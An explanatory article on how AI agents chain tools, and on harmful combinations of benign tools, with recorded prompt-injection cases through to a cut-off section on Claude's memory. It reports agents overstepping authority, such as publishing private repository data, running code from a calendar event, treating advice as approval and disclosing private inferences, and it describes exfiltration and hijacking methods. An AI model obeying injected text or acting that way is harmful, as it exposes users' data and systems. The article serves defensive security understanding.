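# Automatic Tool Chaining in AI Agents and the Unintended Combination of Capabilities

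## How an AI agent joins separate tools into one chain

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that carries out the model's requests. The model can request an action, such as reading a file, searching the web or sending a message, and use the result to choose the next one. Each function it can call this way is a tool. When the output or effect of one call shapes a later call, the calls form a chain. Almost everything useful that agents do involves chains, but chains also create a security problem, because reviewers usually examine tools one at a time while the agent uses them together. A tool that reads private files and a tool that posts to the web can each pass review, but an agent with both can post the private files.

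### Tools, extensions and one shared context

The model receives each tool as a short piece of text consisting of a name, a description of what the tool does, and a schema, which lists the arguments the tool accepts. According to *How tool use works*, Anthropic's guide for developers who use its Claude models, the model emits a structured request, the surrounding application runs the operation, and the result goes back into the conversation. The model never receives the tool's code and has to rely on the description, so if the description leaves out a side effect, the model cannot find that out before the call.

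An extension is any add-on that gives an agent new tools or procedures. Many extensions use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI applications discover and call tools offered by separate programs, called MCP servers. According to the MCP documentation, the application, such as Claude Desktop, is called the host and connects to one or more servers. It requests a list of tools from each server and passes along the model's calls. A connector is a link to an outside service, such as a mailbox or a document store, and often runs on an MCP server. The user typically switches it on by signing in. "Plugin" is an older, looser word for the same sort of thing.

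Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* defines a skill as a folder of instructions, scripts and resources that an agent loads when a task needs it. Anthropic published the format as an open standard in December 2025. The core of a skill is a file that explains in ordinary prose what the skill does and when to use it. This documentation is in effect part of the program, because the model itself reads it and reasons from it. *Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as a difference from normal software packages.

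The model works from a body of text called the context window, which does not reset between steps of a session. According to Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, the system prompt, the tool definitions, the conversation and the inputs and outputs of every tool call all accumulate there. The agent loads a short summary of each skill at the start and the full instructions only when it uses the skill. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* gives the example of five MCP servers (GitHub, Slack, Sentry, Grafana and Splunk) whose 58 tool definitions take up about 55,000 tokens, or word fragments, before the conversation starts. Text from unrelated suppliers therefore ends up in the same context window, and a sentence in one supplier's description can affect how the model uses another supplier's tool.

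### The agent's cycle and its handoffs

Agents of this kind run a loop:

1. The application sends the model the user's request, the tool definitions and the conversation so far.
2. The model either answers in text or names a tool and fills in its arguments.
3. The application checks its permission settings, runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation.
4. The model reads the result and chooses again. The loop normally ends when the model replies without asking for a tool.

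Suppose a manager asks an AI agent which members of the engineering team went over their travel budget last quarter. In Anthropic's example of this request, the agent has three tools. One lists the people in a department with their ID numbers and job levels, another returns a person's expenses for a quarter, and the third returns the budget limit for a job level.

The model starts by calling the directory tool with the word "engineering" and gets back twenty people. It then copies each person's ID into a call to the expenses tool. This is a handoff, a step where the agent carries something from one tool's result into the next tool's input. Each of the twenty calls returns 50 to 100 lines of flights, hotels and meals. In a second handoff, the model copies the job levels from the directory result into calls to the budget tool. It then adds up the expenses, compares them with the limits and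 replies with two or three names.

The model used the job levels from the directory tool in its call to the budget tool, although it called the expenses tool in between. Anything in the context can be an argument for any later call, so a chain can branch or skip steps. The expense lines also stay in the context after the model finishes its answer. If the manager's next request involves a tool that sends messages, the model could include those lines in a message.

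None of the three tools refers to the other two. The model connected them using their names and descriptions. MCP relies on the same ability even within a single server. In the July 2026 specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the protocol has no session that ties one call to the next. A server that keeps a shopping basket returns an identifier for it, and the model has to include that identifier in each later call. The identifier appears in the messages as an ordinary string in a result and then as an ordinary argument, with no marker to show that it links the calls.

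Some tools in a chain pass data to each other outside the model's context. *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026), a security analysis of MCP tools, lists files, browser state, environment variables and shared databases among the ways one tool's results can reach another. If one tool writes a file and another later opens it, the second tool may receive contents that the model never read.

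### What "automatic" means

In a conventional program, a developer decides that function A runs before function B, and a reviewer can read that order in the source code. An agent's tool order does not exist until the agent runs. Zha and colleagues illustrate this with call graphs, which show which functions call which others and which security analysts use to trace data through a program. Even with the complete source of two MCP tools, a conventional call graph shows no link between them, because neither calls the other. The model or a user connects them later.

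The chains can be long. According to Anthropic, a quick question takes one or two rounds, while a task such as reworking a login module takes dozens of tool calls, with the model changing its approach after each result. The company's toolkit for building agents sets no limit on the number of rounds by default.

People can still supervise automatic tool chaining. The Model Context Protocol specification describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can discover and call them on its own, but it also says that a human SHOULD always be able to deny a call. In a technical standard, SHOULD marks a recommendation and is weaker than MUST. Applications commonly let users approve some tools in advance, block others and choose to be asked about the rest.

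These permissions attach to single tools and single calls. According to Li and colleagues, the agent usually checks whether it may invoke each skill, but not whether it may combine them. A user who has allowed an agent to read files, and on another occasion to send messages, was not asked in either case whether the contents of the files may go into the messages. An attentive user can notice file contents in an outgoing message if the confirmation prompt displays its full text, and the MCP specification recommends showing tool inputs for this reason.

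What the agent can reach is the union of everything installed. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Skills Collide*, write Cap(X) for the set of capabilities that a skill or a group of skills provides. Take a research assistant A that can only read files and a helper B that can only send data over the network:

Cap(A) = {read files}
Cap(B) = {send over network}
Cap(A and B together) = {read files, send over network}

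Under a policy that forbids any object from having both capabilities, A and B each pass, but the pair fails. Wang and colleagues conclude that the unit to judge is the installed set, meaning all the extensions available to one agent in one session.

Their model assumes that all installed skills share a single runtime with no isolation between them. They call this a common worst case and note that sandboxes, network allowlists and confirmation prompts can reduce the danger. But many agents have broad capabilities before the user installs anything. Anthropic, for example, lists file reading and editing, shell commands and web access among the built-in tools of its coding agent. For an agent like that, a new extension may add only a new source of outside text or a new procedure to follow, rather than a new capability.

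### Tool search and calls written in code

Two features that Anthropic announced in November 2025, and that OpenAI now also documents, change the shape of chains.

Tool search removes a practical limit on how many tools an agent can have. According to Anthropic's *Tool search tool*, Claude becomes much worse at picking the right tool once it has more than 30 to 50 to choose from. With search, the application can register hundreds or thousands of tools but keep most of their definitions out of the context. When the model needs a tool, it searches the catalogue, and the full definitions of the three to five closest matches load into the context. OpenAI adds newly found tools at the end of the context window.

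The agent's working set of tools therefore forms during the run, depending partly on how well a supplier's description matches a query. An auditor can still list every tool the agent might use, because Anthropic requires the developer to submit the whole catalogue with the request. But the auditor can predict little from the session's opening context about which tools the agent will chain.

In programmatic tool calling, the model writes a short program that calls several tools and runs in an isolated environment. For the travel budget question, one script can fetch the team, look up all twenty people, compare the totals and return only the few relevant names. Anthropic says this reduces roughly 200 kilobytes of raw expense data to 1 kilobyte. Variables in the script now carry results from one tool to the next, and the model writes the script before seeing any of the data.

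Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* explains that the script pauses whenever it calls one of the developer's own tools, and the application receives the call with a label identifying the script that made it. Logs and permission checks in the application can therefore still work. The model, however, receives only what the script finally prints, so it cannot notice something odd in an intermediate result and stop. This also keeps a hostile sentence hidden in an expense line from reaching the model, unless the script prints it.

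Anthropic does not let scripts call tools that come through its MCP connector, but OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* does allow scripts to call MCP tools. A tool's approval policy can pause the script until someone approves the call. OpenAI also advises developers to use direct calls by default for anything that writes data or needs approval, "to preserve a clear authorization boundary".

### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

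Prompt injection is text in a web page, email or file that the model treats as an instruction although the user did not give it. It works because tool results enter the same context as the user's request, also as text, and no mechanism forces the model to follow only the user's request. In a chain, a successful injection lets an outsider influence which tool the agent calls next and what the agent passes to it.

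In computer security, the wider problem is called the confused deputy problem. A confused deputy is a program that has some authority and is tricked into using it for someone who lacks it. Norm Hardy described the original case in 1988. A compiler had permission to write to a system's billing file, but its users did not. A user named the billing file as the destination for some output, and the compiler overwrote the bills. An agent can end up in the compiler's position. The stranger who leaves a comment on a public page cannot open the user's files, but the agent that reads the comment can. Permission checks do not stop the agent from misusing this access, because it has permission to open the files.

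Not every harmful chain involves an attacker, and it helps to keep three situations apart.

A tool chain can cause harm even when every tool works as documented and nobody intends harm. The manager asks the agent to share the budget result with the team, and the model posts every expense line, including medical receipts, to a channel that outside contractors can read. A scanner for malicious code or a filter for injected instructions would not catch this, because neither is present.

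**Benign tools fed hostile content.** Li and colleagues study an attacker who can only leave text where a popular skill will fetch it, such as in a social media comment or on a web page. This attacker cannot alter the user's request, publish a malicious skill or change the agent's software. In one of their examples, an agent uses one skill to read a public issue on GitLab, a code-hosting service, and instructions in the issue lead it to install and run a project with another skill. Both skills had passed the marketplace's security review. Zha and colleagues instead assume the attacker is a remote user who can call a benign server's tools through normal prompts or programming interfaces.

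An extension's author also writes its description. Once a deceptive description is in the context, it can steer the model's use of other tools, even if the model never calls the tool it describes. Under the Model Context Protocol specification, applications should not trust a server's annotations (its own labels for how a tool behaves) unless they trust the server. The specification also allows a server's list of tools to change over time, so a review at installation may not cover what the agent sees a month later. Wang and colleagues note in their survey of earlier work that most existing scanners and detectors for skills examine one skill at a time. That approach is best suited to cases where a single tool is deceptive.

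The model may receive the same sentence from a tool that accurately relays a hostile web page or from a malicious tool that made the sentence up. The difference therefore matters more for an investigation than for how the model processes the text.

### The number of extensions in 2026

Li and colleagues report that by June 2026 SkillsMP, a general registry, had indexed over 1.9 million public skill files from GitHub, and ClawHub, a curated marketplace, hosted more than 65,000 skills. The SkillsMP figure counts files that a crawler found, so it doesn't measure how many people use them. ClawHub scans the scripts and declared permissions of each submitted skill and labels those that pass every check as clean. For MCP, Zha and colleagues assembled a corpus of 10,121 servers with 90,200 tools, about nine per server.

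A marketplace can scan 65,000 skills one by one, but those skills form about 2.1 billion possible pairs and about 46 trillion sets of three. Few of these combinations will ever be installed in one agent, and the marketplace cannot know in advance which ones will, because users choose what to install.

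## The ways harmless tools combine into harm

Most pairs of tools are harmless together. A pair becomes dangerous when one tool passes certain kinds of things to the other, such as secret data, a file, the name of a target, a good review, a piece of advice or an ordinary fact. Reviewing tools one at a time misses each of these for a different reason.

### Private data meets an outward channel

Developers often keep passwords and access keys in an environment file, a text file of settings stored beside their code. *Runaway Reaction* (Zhou, Yang et al., 2026) describes a skill that loads this file so that other programs can use the settings. Another skill sends whatever data it receives to a webhook, a web address that accepts messages from other programs. With both skills installed and neither altered, the agent can pass the loaded keys to the second skill, which posts them to an outside server.

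The loader reads a local file and sends nothing, while the sender has no access to secrets and delivers only what it receives. Someone reviewing either skill separately would correctly find no leak, because the leak happens in the handoff between them. Something still has to make the agent connect the two skills. In this study, an adversary does so by choosing the skills and writing the agent's task.

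Such pairs also exist in popular public code. *Scan Before You Install* (Gandhi, Aviv and colleagues, 2026) scanned 1,587 skills from the 75 most-starred GitHub repositories that contain skills and found two dangerous combinations. One joins a skill that retrieves past conversations to a skill that posts messages on Slack. The other joins a feed monitor to a skill for diagnosing sign-in problems, and can disclose access tokens. The team confirmed each with a test attack. They confirmed far more findings, 53, within single skills, and the count of two doesn't show how many users have both skills in either pair installed.

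The attack version of this mechanism got its usual name from Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. Simon Willison, a software developer who also coined the term "prompt injection", warns against combining three things in one agent:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any route by which an attacker's text or images can reach the model
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry data out

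With all three in place, the adversary no longer has to write the agent's task, because a stranger's email or web page can supply the instruction through prompt injection. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) describes the same parts as a sequence in which the agent takes in the hostile text, collects private data and then discloses it. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) call this "parasitic tool chaining" in *MCP-38*, a catalogue of 38 threats to MCP systems.

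A single tool can meet more than one of the three conditions. An email tool can provide both private data and untrusted content, since anyone can write to the user. According to Willison, GitHub's own MCP server met all three, because it could read public issues written by strangers, open private repositories and publish proposed code changes. Outward channels are also easy to overlook, since a tool that loads an image from the web or shows the user a link to click can carry data out. Vendors have fixed most of the reported leaks in their own products, usually by closing the outward channel, but they cannot do this for a set of tools the user combines.

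Wang and colleagues use "lethal trifecta" for a slightly different set: credential access, file reading and outbound network access. They leave out untrusted content because they regard it as the way an attack arrives, and a scanner cannot detect it as a capability of a skill. Their version can therefore also catch pairs that leak by accident, but it flags many ordinary pairs that no outsider can reach. Requiring untrusted content, as Willison does, would remove some of those, though probably not many for an agent that reads email or browses the web, where untrusted content is always present.

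### One tool relies on what another left behind

Zha and colleagues describe an MCP server with two tools. One writes text to a file. The other runs commands on the computer but rejects any that contain a forbidden word, such as the one for deleting files. It checks only the text of the command, not the contents of any file the command opens. If the file tool has already written a script that deletes files, the command to run that script contains no forbidden word, so the command tool runs it and the files are deleted.

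The file writer passes review because it never runs anything. The command runner passes because it rejects every forbidden command a tester types. But its check is only sound if untrusted people cannot put files on the computer, and the file writer lets them do so. In such cases, the final tool is not dangerous by itself. When Zha and colleagues ran only the last step of 19 confirmed chains, they could not reproduce the harm in any of them.

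Wang and colleagues include this mechanism among their ten forbidden combinations. In their list, file writing plus the ability to start programs makes a persistent backdoor, which is hidden access that an intruder can reuse. Adding outbound network access makes a dropper, which downloads, saves and runs a program. Coding agents usually have all three capabilities built in.

Files that one tool leaves behind can also leak data when another tool collects them. In an example from Gandhi and colleagues, a backup skill copies login keys and cloud credentials into an archive in a shared cache folder. A debugging skill by another author collects recent files from that folder and uploads them to a public clipboard site when it prepares a support request. Its author expected the folder to contain only diagnostic files. In the example, a hostile web page leads the agent to run one skill and then the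 other. But a user who makes a backup in the morning and asks for debugging help in the afternoon could publish the same keys with no attacker involved, and the keys may never enter the model's context.

### A read-only tool supplies the target

Sometimes the agent passes only a name from one skill to another. Suppose one skill lists the files on a company's shared drive, and another changes who may open a file. The listing skill cannot change anything, and the permissions skill has no way to find files. An agent that has both, and a vague request to sort out access problems, could take the payroll file's name from the list and open the file to the whole company.

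Xie, Du and colleagues (2026) call this "capability flow" in *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*. They define it as legitimate skills with different permissions combining through the shared context to exceed an intended safety boundary. Typically, one skill finds the target or other details that another skill needs to act. The definition also covers uploading and reporting what the first skill found, so it overlaps with the leaks of private data described above.

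It is hard to tell from a log whether two calls formed a chain, since an agent may use both skills for unrelated reasons. For their benchmark, SCR-Bench, Xie and colleagues wrote 150 test cases, each with a discovery skill and an acting skill. They count a case as harmful only if the discovery skill found a specific target and the acting skill caused a real change in the test environment that affected that same target. In one version of the test, the request mentions only an ordinary task and doesn't tell the agent to link the skills.

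They measure the danger of a chain by its path risk:

r = a × q

Here a is the probability that the agent follows the chain, and q is the probability that the chain, once followed, does harm. Capability flow raises q by supplying a target, without which an action cannot do anything. A filter that searches outgoing data for secrets would do little to stop this flow, because a file name or device number is often not secret.

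### A favourable report makes a risky step look safe

An agent may refuse to install an unknown package, then install it after another tool has rated it safe. Xie and colleagues call this trust transfer, where an endorsement, audit result or trust assessment from one skill makes a later high-risk action appear legitimate. The agent passes on the assessment, and the installer needs no new data or permission.

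A reviewer would pass the review skill because it only reads and reports. The installer also does well when tested alone. In SCR-Bench, agents almost never installed the harmful packages when no endorsement came first, so someone testing only that step would conclude that the agent was careful. Trust transfer can raise both parts of the path risk by making the agent more likely to continue to the installation and less careful in examining the package.

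The agent's error is to treat a report that a skill appears to have passed a review as a reason to regard the installation itself as legitimate, although the review may have covered something narrower. However, the word "harmless" fits this mechanism less well than it fits the others. The packages in the benchmark are harmful, so endorsing them is wrong, and a thorough test of the review skill could reveal that it approves things it should not.

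### Advice read as permission

Suppose a company's agent uses one skill to check whether payment requests have the right paperwork and another to approve payments. The checking skill reports that a request "appears documented". The agent takes this as the required approval, although no manager has given it. Xie and colleagues use the term authorisation confusion for cases where an agent treats advice or findings from one step as evidence of approval in a later one.

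Both skills can work correctly. The checker cannot approve anything, and its report may be accurate. The approval skill requires authorisation, but the agent decides whether authorisation exists. A prompt injection filter would find nothing, because the report contains no instruction. Trust transfer misleads the agent about whether a step is safe, whereas here the agent could judge the risk correctly and still be wrong about who has agreed to it.

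The evidence for this mechanism is less clear than its definition. Xie and colleagues tested 118 decisions in areas such as finance, privacy and personnel. Risky approvals rose from 15.7% with unrelated context to 27.0% when the agent had only a description of the related task, and to 34.0% with strongly worded advice from another skill. More than half of the increase occurred without advice from any tool. Some of the apparent confusion between tools may be a general tendency to approve requests that come with relevant background.

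### Harmless facts add up to a private one

A user asks an assistant for a weekly expense report. The bank-statement tool returns a restaurant charge that matches a lunch on the user's calendar. The lunch guest is listed in the user's contacts as a recruiter at a competitor, and the user's search history includes a query about whether non-compete agreements are valid. The assistant infers that the user may be looking for another job and mentions this in the report, which goes to the user's manager.

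This example comes from Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More*, who define the problem by three conditions. Let S be a conclusion about the user that the task does not require:

1. S is sensitive.
2. No single tool result supports S.
3. Some set of two or more tool results supports S.

"Supports" means that language-model judges, using a fixed rubric, find S well founded, not that S follows logically. A reviewer who looks at one tool at a time checks the second condition, so every case that fits the definition passes such a review. The user may also have authorised every tool, including the one that sends the report.

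Qiao and colleagues built each of their 1,000 test cases from a sensitive conclusion. They split it into two to five fragments and placed each fragment in a tool result that also held something the task needed. Then they wrote an innocent request that required all of those results. Six models completed 98.0% of the tasks on average and disclosed the private conclusion in 88.6% of them. The leakage rate was 78.7% when the task needed two tools and 93.4% when it needed five. Since every case contains a private conclusion by design, these figures describe what agents do when one can be inferred from their tool results, not how often that happens in ordinary use.

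The models could have finished the work without disclosing anything. In one case, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-32B received identical tool results and had to check whether two records matched. Both confirmed the match, but Qwen3-32B also explained that a coded marker in the records referred to custody and a court outcome. Among four models with their reasoning modes switched on, an instruction to include only what the task required reduced leakage from 81.4% to 69.8%.

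Intelligence analysts call this problem the mosaic effect, in which unclassified pieces together reveal something classified. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) compares it to the inference problem in databases, where a series of permitted queries can expose a protected record. The permitted combinations are much harder to list in advance for an agent, because it combines changing results from many sources in free text, while database research usually assumes fixed data and statistical queries. *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?* (2026) shows that ordinary records of an agent's tool calls can also expose attributes of the user that go beyond the task, even when no tool is malicious.

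### A dishonest tool inserts itself into other tools' work

The mechanisms above can work without a malicious tool. *Les Dissonances*, a paper by Li, Cui and colleagues from the NDSS security symposium of February 2026, studies an attacker who has already got one into the agent's installed set. The attacker presents the tool as a helper for another, popular tool. For example, if a video-search tool needs its input in a particular format, the helper is described as preparing that input, and the agent tends to call it before searching for videos. Other helpers are described as checking a result, and the agent calls them afterwards.

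From this position the attacker can harvest data that belongs to other parts of the task. The malicious tool cannot read the agent's context by itself, but it can request the user's current address for a supposed location check, and the agent fills it in. The attacker can also pollute the input or output of a legitimate tool. One demonstration tool, presented as a validator of financial data, raised the stock prices in that data by 10%. In one test run, a helper tool replaced Netflix's stock symbol with Nike's.

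To find out how many tools an attacker could exploit in this way, the researchers built Chord, a program that generates a malicious companion for a given tool and tries it on a working agent. Chord tests the companion before and after the target tool, with five rounds in each position and a new user request each round. If hijacking succeeds in fewer than three of the five rounds, Chord revises the companion and tests it again. The researchers gathered 281 tools from LangChain and LlamaIndex, two widely used frameworks for building agents, and ran Chord on the 66 they could set up without paid accounts or elaborate outside services.

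| Result | Tools affected, out of 66 |
| --- | --- |
| Agent called the malicious companion | 50 (75%) |
| Companion harvested data | 48 (72%) |
| Companion polluted input or results | 45 (68%) |

A tool counts as affected if the attack worked in at least one of the five rounds in either position. That is a low threshold, and the hijackings were often much more reliable. Among the 50 hijacked tools, the median success rate was 100% when the companion ran first, and 60% or 80%, depending on the framework, when it ran second. The weakness is in how the agent chooses helper tools, so the 50 tools that Li, Cui and colleagues describe as vulnerable need not contain any flaw themselves.

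The hijacking rate depended heavily on the model running the agent. Companions placed before their targets hijacked agents running GPT-4o in 75.2% of attempts, compared with 25.9% for Llama-4-Scout, a smaller model that often failed to understand that one tool was supposed to depend on another. In this comparison, the ability to recognize such dependencies, which helps an agent chain tools, also made it easier to hijack. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

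The team also tried four existing defences on a sample of ten tools. With the companion in first position, hijacking succeeded in 78% of attempts without a defence and in 60% to 77% with one. Most of these defences try to detect text or tools that don't fit the task, and the companion is designed to fit it. A reviewer examining the companion alone is more likely to spot a problem than one examining honest tools, because there is a deception to find. But the companion may work as described, and its wording is weak evidence of deception, since the descriptions of popular honest tools also include instructions to always use them.

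### Which mechanisms need an attacker

The dishonest companion involves an attacker by definition. The lethal trifecta does too, because its untrusted content matters as a way for an attacker to deliver instructions. The other mechanisms can also cause harm by accident.

| Mechanism | How it can happen by accident | What an attacker can add |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Private data meets an outward channel | The agent includes too much in a message | A choice of which data to send and where |
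| One tool relies on what another left behind | A support upload includes a backup of keys | A harmful file for another tool to run |
| A read-only tool supplies the target | The agent picks the wrong item from a list | Text that steers the agent to a chosen item |
| A favourable report | A mistaken review leads to a faulty installation | The harmful package, or a false review |
| Advice read as permission | An accurate finding passes for approval | A request written to attract a mild finding |
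| Harmless facts add up | The agent volunteers an inference | Questions that draw the inference out |

Researchers have tested these possibilities unevenly. Zhou et al. and Zha et al. assume an adversary, so their results provide little evidence of how often the same chains would form by accident. Qiao et al. study cases without an attacker, where the user's request is innocent, the tools work as advertised, and nobody has tampered with the data. Keeping all hostile text out of the agent's context would stop an attack through a stranger's email, but it would not stop the expense report from revealing the recruiter to the manager.

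## Recorded cases, from ChatGPT plugins to desktop extensions

Most publicly known cases of harmful tool chains are demonstrations. A security researcher sets up an agent, plants hostile text where the agent will read it, and reports what the agent does. A demonstration proves that at least one model followed the chain at least once, but nobody outside the experiment is harmed. In one case from 2023, the worst documented, the chain seems to have formed by accident in an ordinary user's conversation.

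### Email theft through two ChatGPT plugins

In 2023, ChatGPT users could connect the chatbot to outside services through plugins. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes the blog Embrace The Red, noticed that the output of one plugin could trigger another. In an early test, ChatGPT opened a web page and then searched for flights with the Expedia plugin, only because of an instruction in the page's text.

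An unwanted flight search does little damage, so Rehberger looked for a plugin with more authority. Zapier's plugin acts on the user's behalf once the user has signed in, and it could read email, Google Drive and Slack. WebPilot, another plugin, fetched web pages. Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained* describes what happened with both switched on:

1. The user has ChatGPT open a web page. WebPilot returns the text of the page, which includes the attacker's instructions.
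2. ChatGPT calls Zapier, retrieves the user's latest email and summarises it in 20 words.
3. ChatGPT adds the summary to the end of a web address on the attacker's server and has WebPilot open that address. The server receives the summary as part of the request.

Two plugins supplied all three parts of the lethal trifecta because WebPilot both brought in the hostile text and leaked the email.

Rehberger called this cross-plugin request forgery, after cross-site request forgery, an older attack on web browsers. In the browser attack, a web page makes the visitor's browser send a request the visitor never intended, for example one that changes the firewall settings on a home router. The browser is the confused deputy in that attack, and ChatGPT has the same role in the plugin version. A forged browser request mainly endangers operations that change something, since the attacker's page normally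 cannot read the reply. ChatGPT can read the reply and pass it on, so Rehberger warned that plugins that only read data were vulnerable too.

In *Let ChatGPT visit a website and have your email stolen*, Willison called this the first working demonstration he had seen of an attack that stole private data through ChatGPT plugins. At that point Rehberger had published a screenshot but not the hostile text, so outsiders could not easily repeat the test. The later write-up on the blog included the text and reports no victims.

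Zapier responded quickly by requiring the user to confirm the action and checking that the confirmation came from the user. Without that check, an attacker's instructions could make ChatGPT follow the confirmation link itself. Rehberger also wanted a general solution from OpenAI, since Zapier's fix protected only Zapier's users.

### An issue that nobody asked for

Rehberger then demonstrated an attack using Chat With Code, a plugin that let ChatGPT act inside a user's account on GitHub, a code-hosting service. Injected instructions led ChatGPT to make the user's private repositories public.

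Soon afterwards, a Reddit user posted that ChatGPT had unexpectedly created a GitHub issue, an entry in a project's list of bugs and tasks. According to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Removes the "Chat with Code" Plugin From Store*, comments under the post showed that the user had enabled two plugins, Link Reader and Chat With Code. The story reached the front page of Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers. A few hours later, OpenAI removed Chat With Code from its store for breaking the rule that plugins must ask for the user's confirmation.

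No attacker is known, so the case suggests that an agent can take an unauthorised action through its plugins without anyone trying to make it do so. But it is weak evidence of chaining, because Rehberger says only that the issue "appears to be by accident" and does not establish what Link Reader had fetched or whether ChatGPT had used it at all. Something in a linked document may have prompted ChatGPT to file the issue, or ChatGPT may equally have decided to file it from the conversation alone, with Link Reader switched on but not involved. The only reported damage was the unwanted issue.

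A confirmation step in Chat With Code would have let the user stop the post. Removing the plugin fixed that weakness, but Rehberger noted that other plugins remained vulnerable.

### Private GitHub data in a public pull request

The plugins in these cases came from different suppliers. In May 2025, researchers at Invariant Labs, a security company in Zurich, produced a similar leak with a single extension, GitHub's own MCP server. Their report, *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), describes a test account with several private repositories and one public repository containing a simple Pac-Man game. The researchers connected the account to Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus.

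Anyone on GitHub can write an issue in a public repository, and the researchers planted one that contained hostile instructions. The user made a harmless request that concerned only the public repository's open issues. Claude read the planted issue, fetched information from the private repositories and wrote it into a pull request (a proposed change to a project's code). The pull request was in the public repository, so anyone could read it. It included the names of private projects, the user's salary and a plan to move to South America.

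The data moved from private to public repositories within one service and under one login. The user's access token covered both, so GitHub had no reason to refuse any of the calls. Invariant Labs said that the server's code had no flaw and that GitHub alone could not solve the problem by patching it. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* also described everything as "working as designed".

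By default, Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call, so the leak can happen only if the user has chosen "Always Allow" or approves the calls without reading them. Invariant Labs says many users choose "Always Allow", but gives no figure. DevClass adds that even users who keep the prompts on are safe only if they check the details every time, which becomes burdensome when an agent makes many calls.

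Invariant Labs published the repository and the full record of the conversation, which are good evidence that the chain works. But it did not publish a success rate, so the demonstration does not give a value for *a* in path risk, the probability that an agent follows the chain. The company also says the vulnerability affects any agent that uses the server, whatever the model. That's true of the path itself, since any such agent with access to both kinds of repository could move data between them. The experiment did not test how often other models would do so.

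Invariant Labs also had a product to sell. The post recommends the company's own monitoring tools, and two months later Invariant Labs (2025), by then the research division of the security company Snyk, released a preview of "toxic flow analysis", a method of looking for such chains in advance. The post's simplest recommendation, which requires no purchase, is to limit an agent to one repository per session so that it cannot carry data from a private repository to a public one. The drawback is that some legitimate tasks involve several repositories.

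A proposal on the server's issue list would instead have hidden any text written by people without permission to change the repository. DevClass called this interesting but crude, because it would also hide many useful bug reports written by outsiders.

In August 2025, GitHub (2025) announced that its hosted MCP server would scan the inputs of tool calls involving public repositories for exposed secrets, such as access tokens. The server blocks calls that contain them, but most users can override the block. GitHub presented the change as a protection against prompt injection, and warned that it would not stop leaks of other kinds of data. The scan would probably not have stopped the Invariant Labs pull request, which exposed a salary and a plan to move abroad.

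### A calendar entry that ran code

LayerX, a browser security company, published a case on 9 February 2026 in which the chain ended with an attacker's program running on the user's computer, rather than a data leak.

Claude Desktop Extensions are MCP servers that users install with one click. According to LayerX's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability*, the extensions run with the user's full privileges and without the sandbox that confines browser extensions. LayerX's test combined a Google Calendar connector, which reads appointments, with Desktop Commander, an extension that can run commands on the computer.

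The researchers asked Claude to check the latest events in the calendar and "take care of it". One event, titled like a routine task, contained instructions to download a project from the internet and run its build file. Claude read the instructions through the calendar connector and followed them using Desktop Commander. The downloaded code then ran on the computer with no further action by the user.

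LayerX argues that calendar data should never reach a tool like Desktop Commander automatically unless the user has given informed consent at least once. It says no legitimate scenario calls for this, which seems too strong. A developer could easily put "update the project and build it" in a calendar and want an agent to do it. LayerX's hostile event looked much like such a reminder. The company stresses that the event contained no hidden text or clever wording, so a filter that looks for suspicious phrasing would have found little to flag. The event differed from a legitimate reminder in who wrote it and where the code came from.

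LayerX reported the problem to Anthropic, which declined to fix it. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*, Anthropic said the problem "falls outside our current threat model", the set of attacks that the product is supposed to withstand. It regards the extensions as local development tools that users choose, configure and grant permissions to. A spokesperson added that the attack works only on someone who deliberately installed these tools and allowed them to run without prompts, and advised users to be as careful with MCP servers as with any other third-party software.

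This is an important correction to LayerX's account, which says that the attack needs no confirmation prompt but does not mention that the user must first have turned the prompts off. However, a user who lets each of the two tools run without prompts has not decided that strangers' calendar events may become commands. The caution that Anthropic advises would not have prevented the attack either, because both extensions worked as intended.

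Roy Paz, the LayerX researcher behind the report, argued that AI companies encourage users to give these tools deep access but do not consider themselves responsible for the result. He called for a "shared responsibility" model that defines who must secure which layer. LayerX sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in how seriously people take such problems. The severity rating of 10 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a standard scale for software flaws, was Paz's own judgement.

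LayerX says the flaw affects more than 10,000 active users and 50 extensions, but it does not name anyone whose computer an attacker took over. The number of people at risk from this particular chain is probably lower than 10,000, because a victim needs a tool that reads outside text, a tool that runs commands, and permission for both to run unprompted. LayerX does not say how many of the 10,000 had all three.

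The figure has nevertheless been publicly recorded as harm in the monitor of AI incidents run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The entry, *Zero-Click RCE Vulnerability in Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes 10,000+ Users*, includes an AI-generated explanation that classifies the finding as an incident that had "directly led to harm", although it also identifies no victim. The explanation's phrase "realized harm potential" confuses what could happen with what did. The OECD cautions that entries in the monitor do not represent its official views. Incident counts from such a database will include some demonstrations.

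LayerX reported that the path remained open. Anthropic had announced no change to the product by 10 February, when Infosecurity Magazine added the company's comments to its article. It is unclear whether Anthropic has restricted the path since then.

### Claude's memory and a read-only web tool

Anthropic responded differently to a leak in its main chat assistant five months later. In *The Memory Heist*, Paul (2026) combined two features that Anthropic built into Claude, so the user did not have to install any extension. The first was memory, which gives Claude a regularly updated summary of the user's recent conversations at the start of each new one and lets it search older ones. The second was a tool for fetching web pages.

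The fetch tool can only read, but the addresses it opens can carry data out, as they did through WebPilot in 2023. Anthropic had anticipated this and allowed Claude to open an address only if at least one of these conditions held:

- the user had typed it
- a web search had returned it
- it appeared as a link on a page that Claude had already fetched

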